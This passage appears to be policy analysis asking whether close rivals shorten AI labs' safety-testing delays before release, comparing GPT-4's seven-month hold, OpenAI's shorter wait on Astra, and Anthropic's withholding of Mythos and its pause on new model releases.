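An older case gives some support to the idea that close rivals shorten delays. MTS Live notes that OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months for alignment testing, and the model then led Epoch AI's index for about a year. In 2026, when a rival could match a leading model within weeks, OpenAI held Astra back for less than a month. The weak version of the argument about the least worried developer predicts this, because a developer with a longer lead can wait longer without losing it. But OpenAI could not have known in 2022 how long its lead would last, and it had much less revenue to lose by waiting. Mythos also doesn't fit the pattern, because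 Anthropic withheld it indefinitely even though OpenAI was a close rival.

Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models, which began on 30 November, should be more informative because its rivals are so close. If one of them releases a clearly stronger model and Anthropic resumes soon afterwards with its safety work unfinished, that would be good evidence that a rival shortened the delay. If Anthropic keeps waiting while customers leave, that would count strongly against the competition view. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to tell which of these happened, if they can see how long its safety staff originally wanted to wait.
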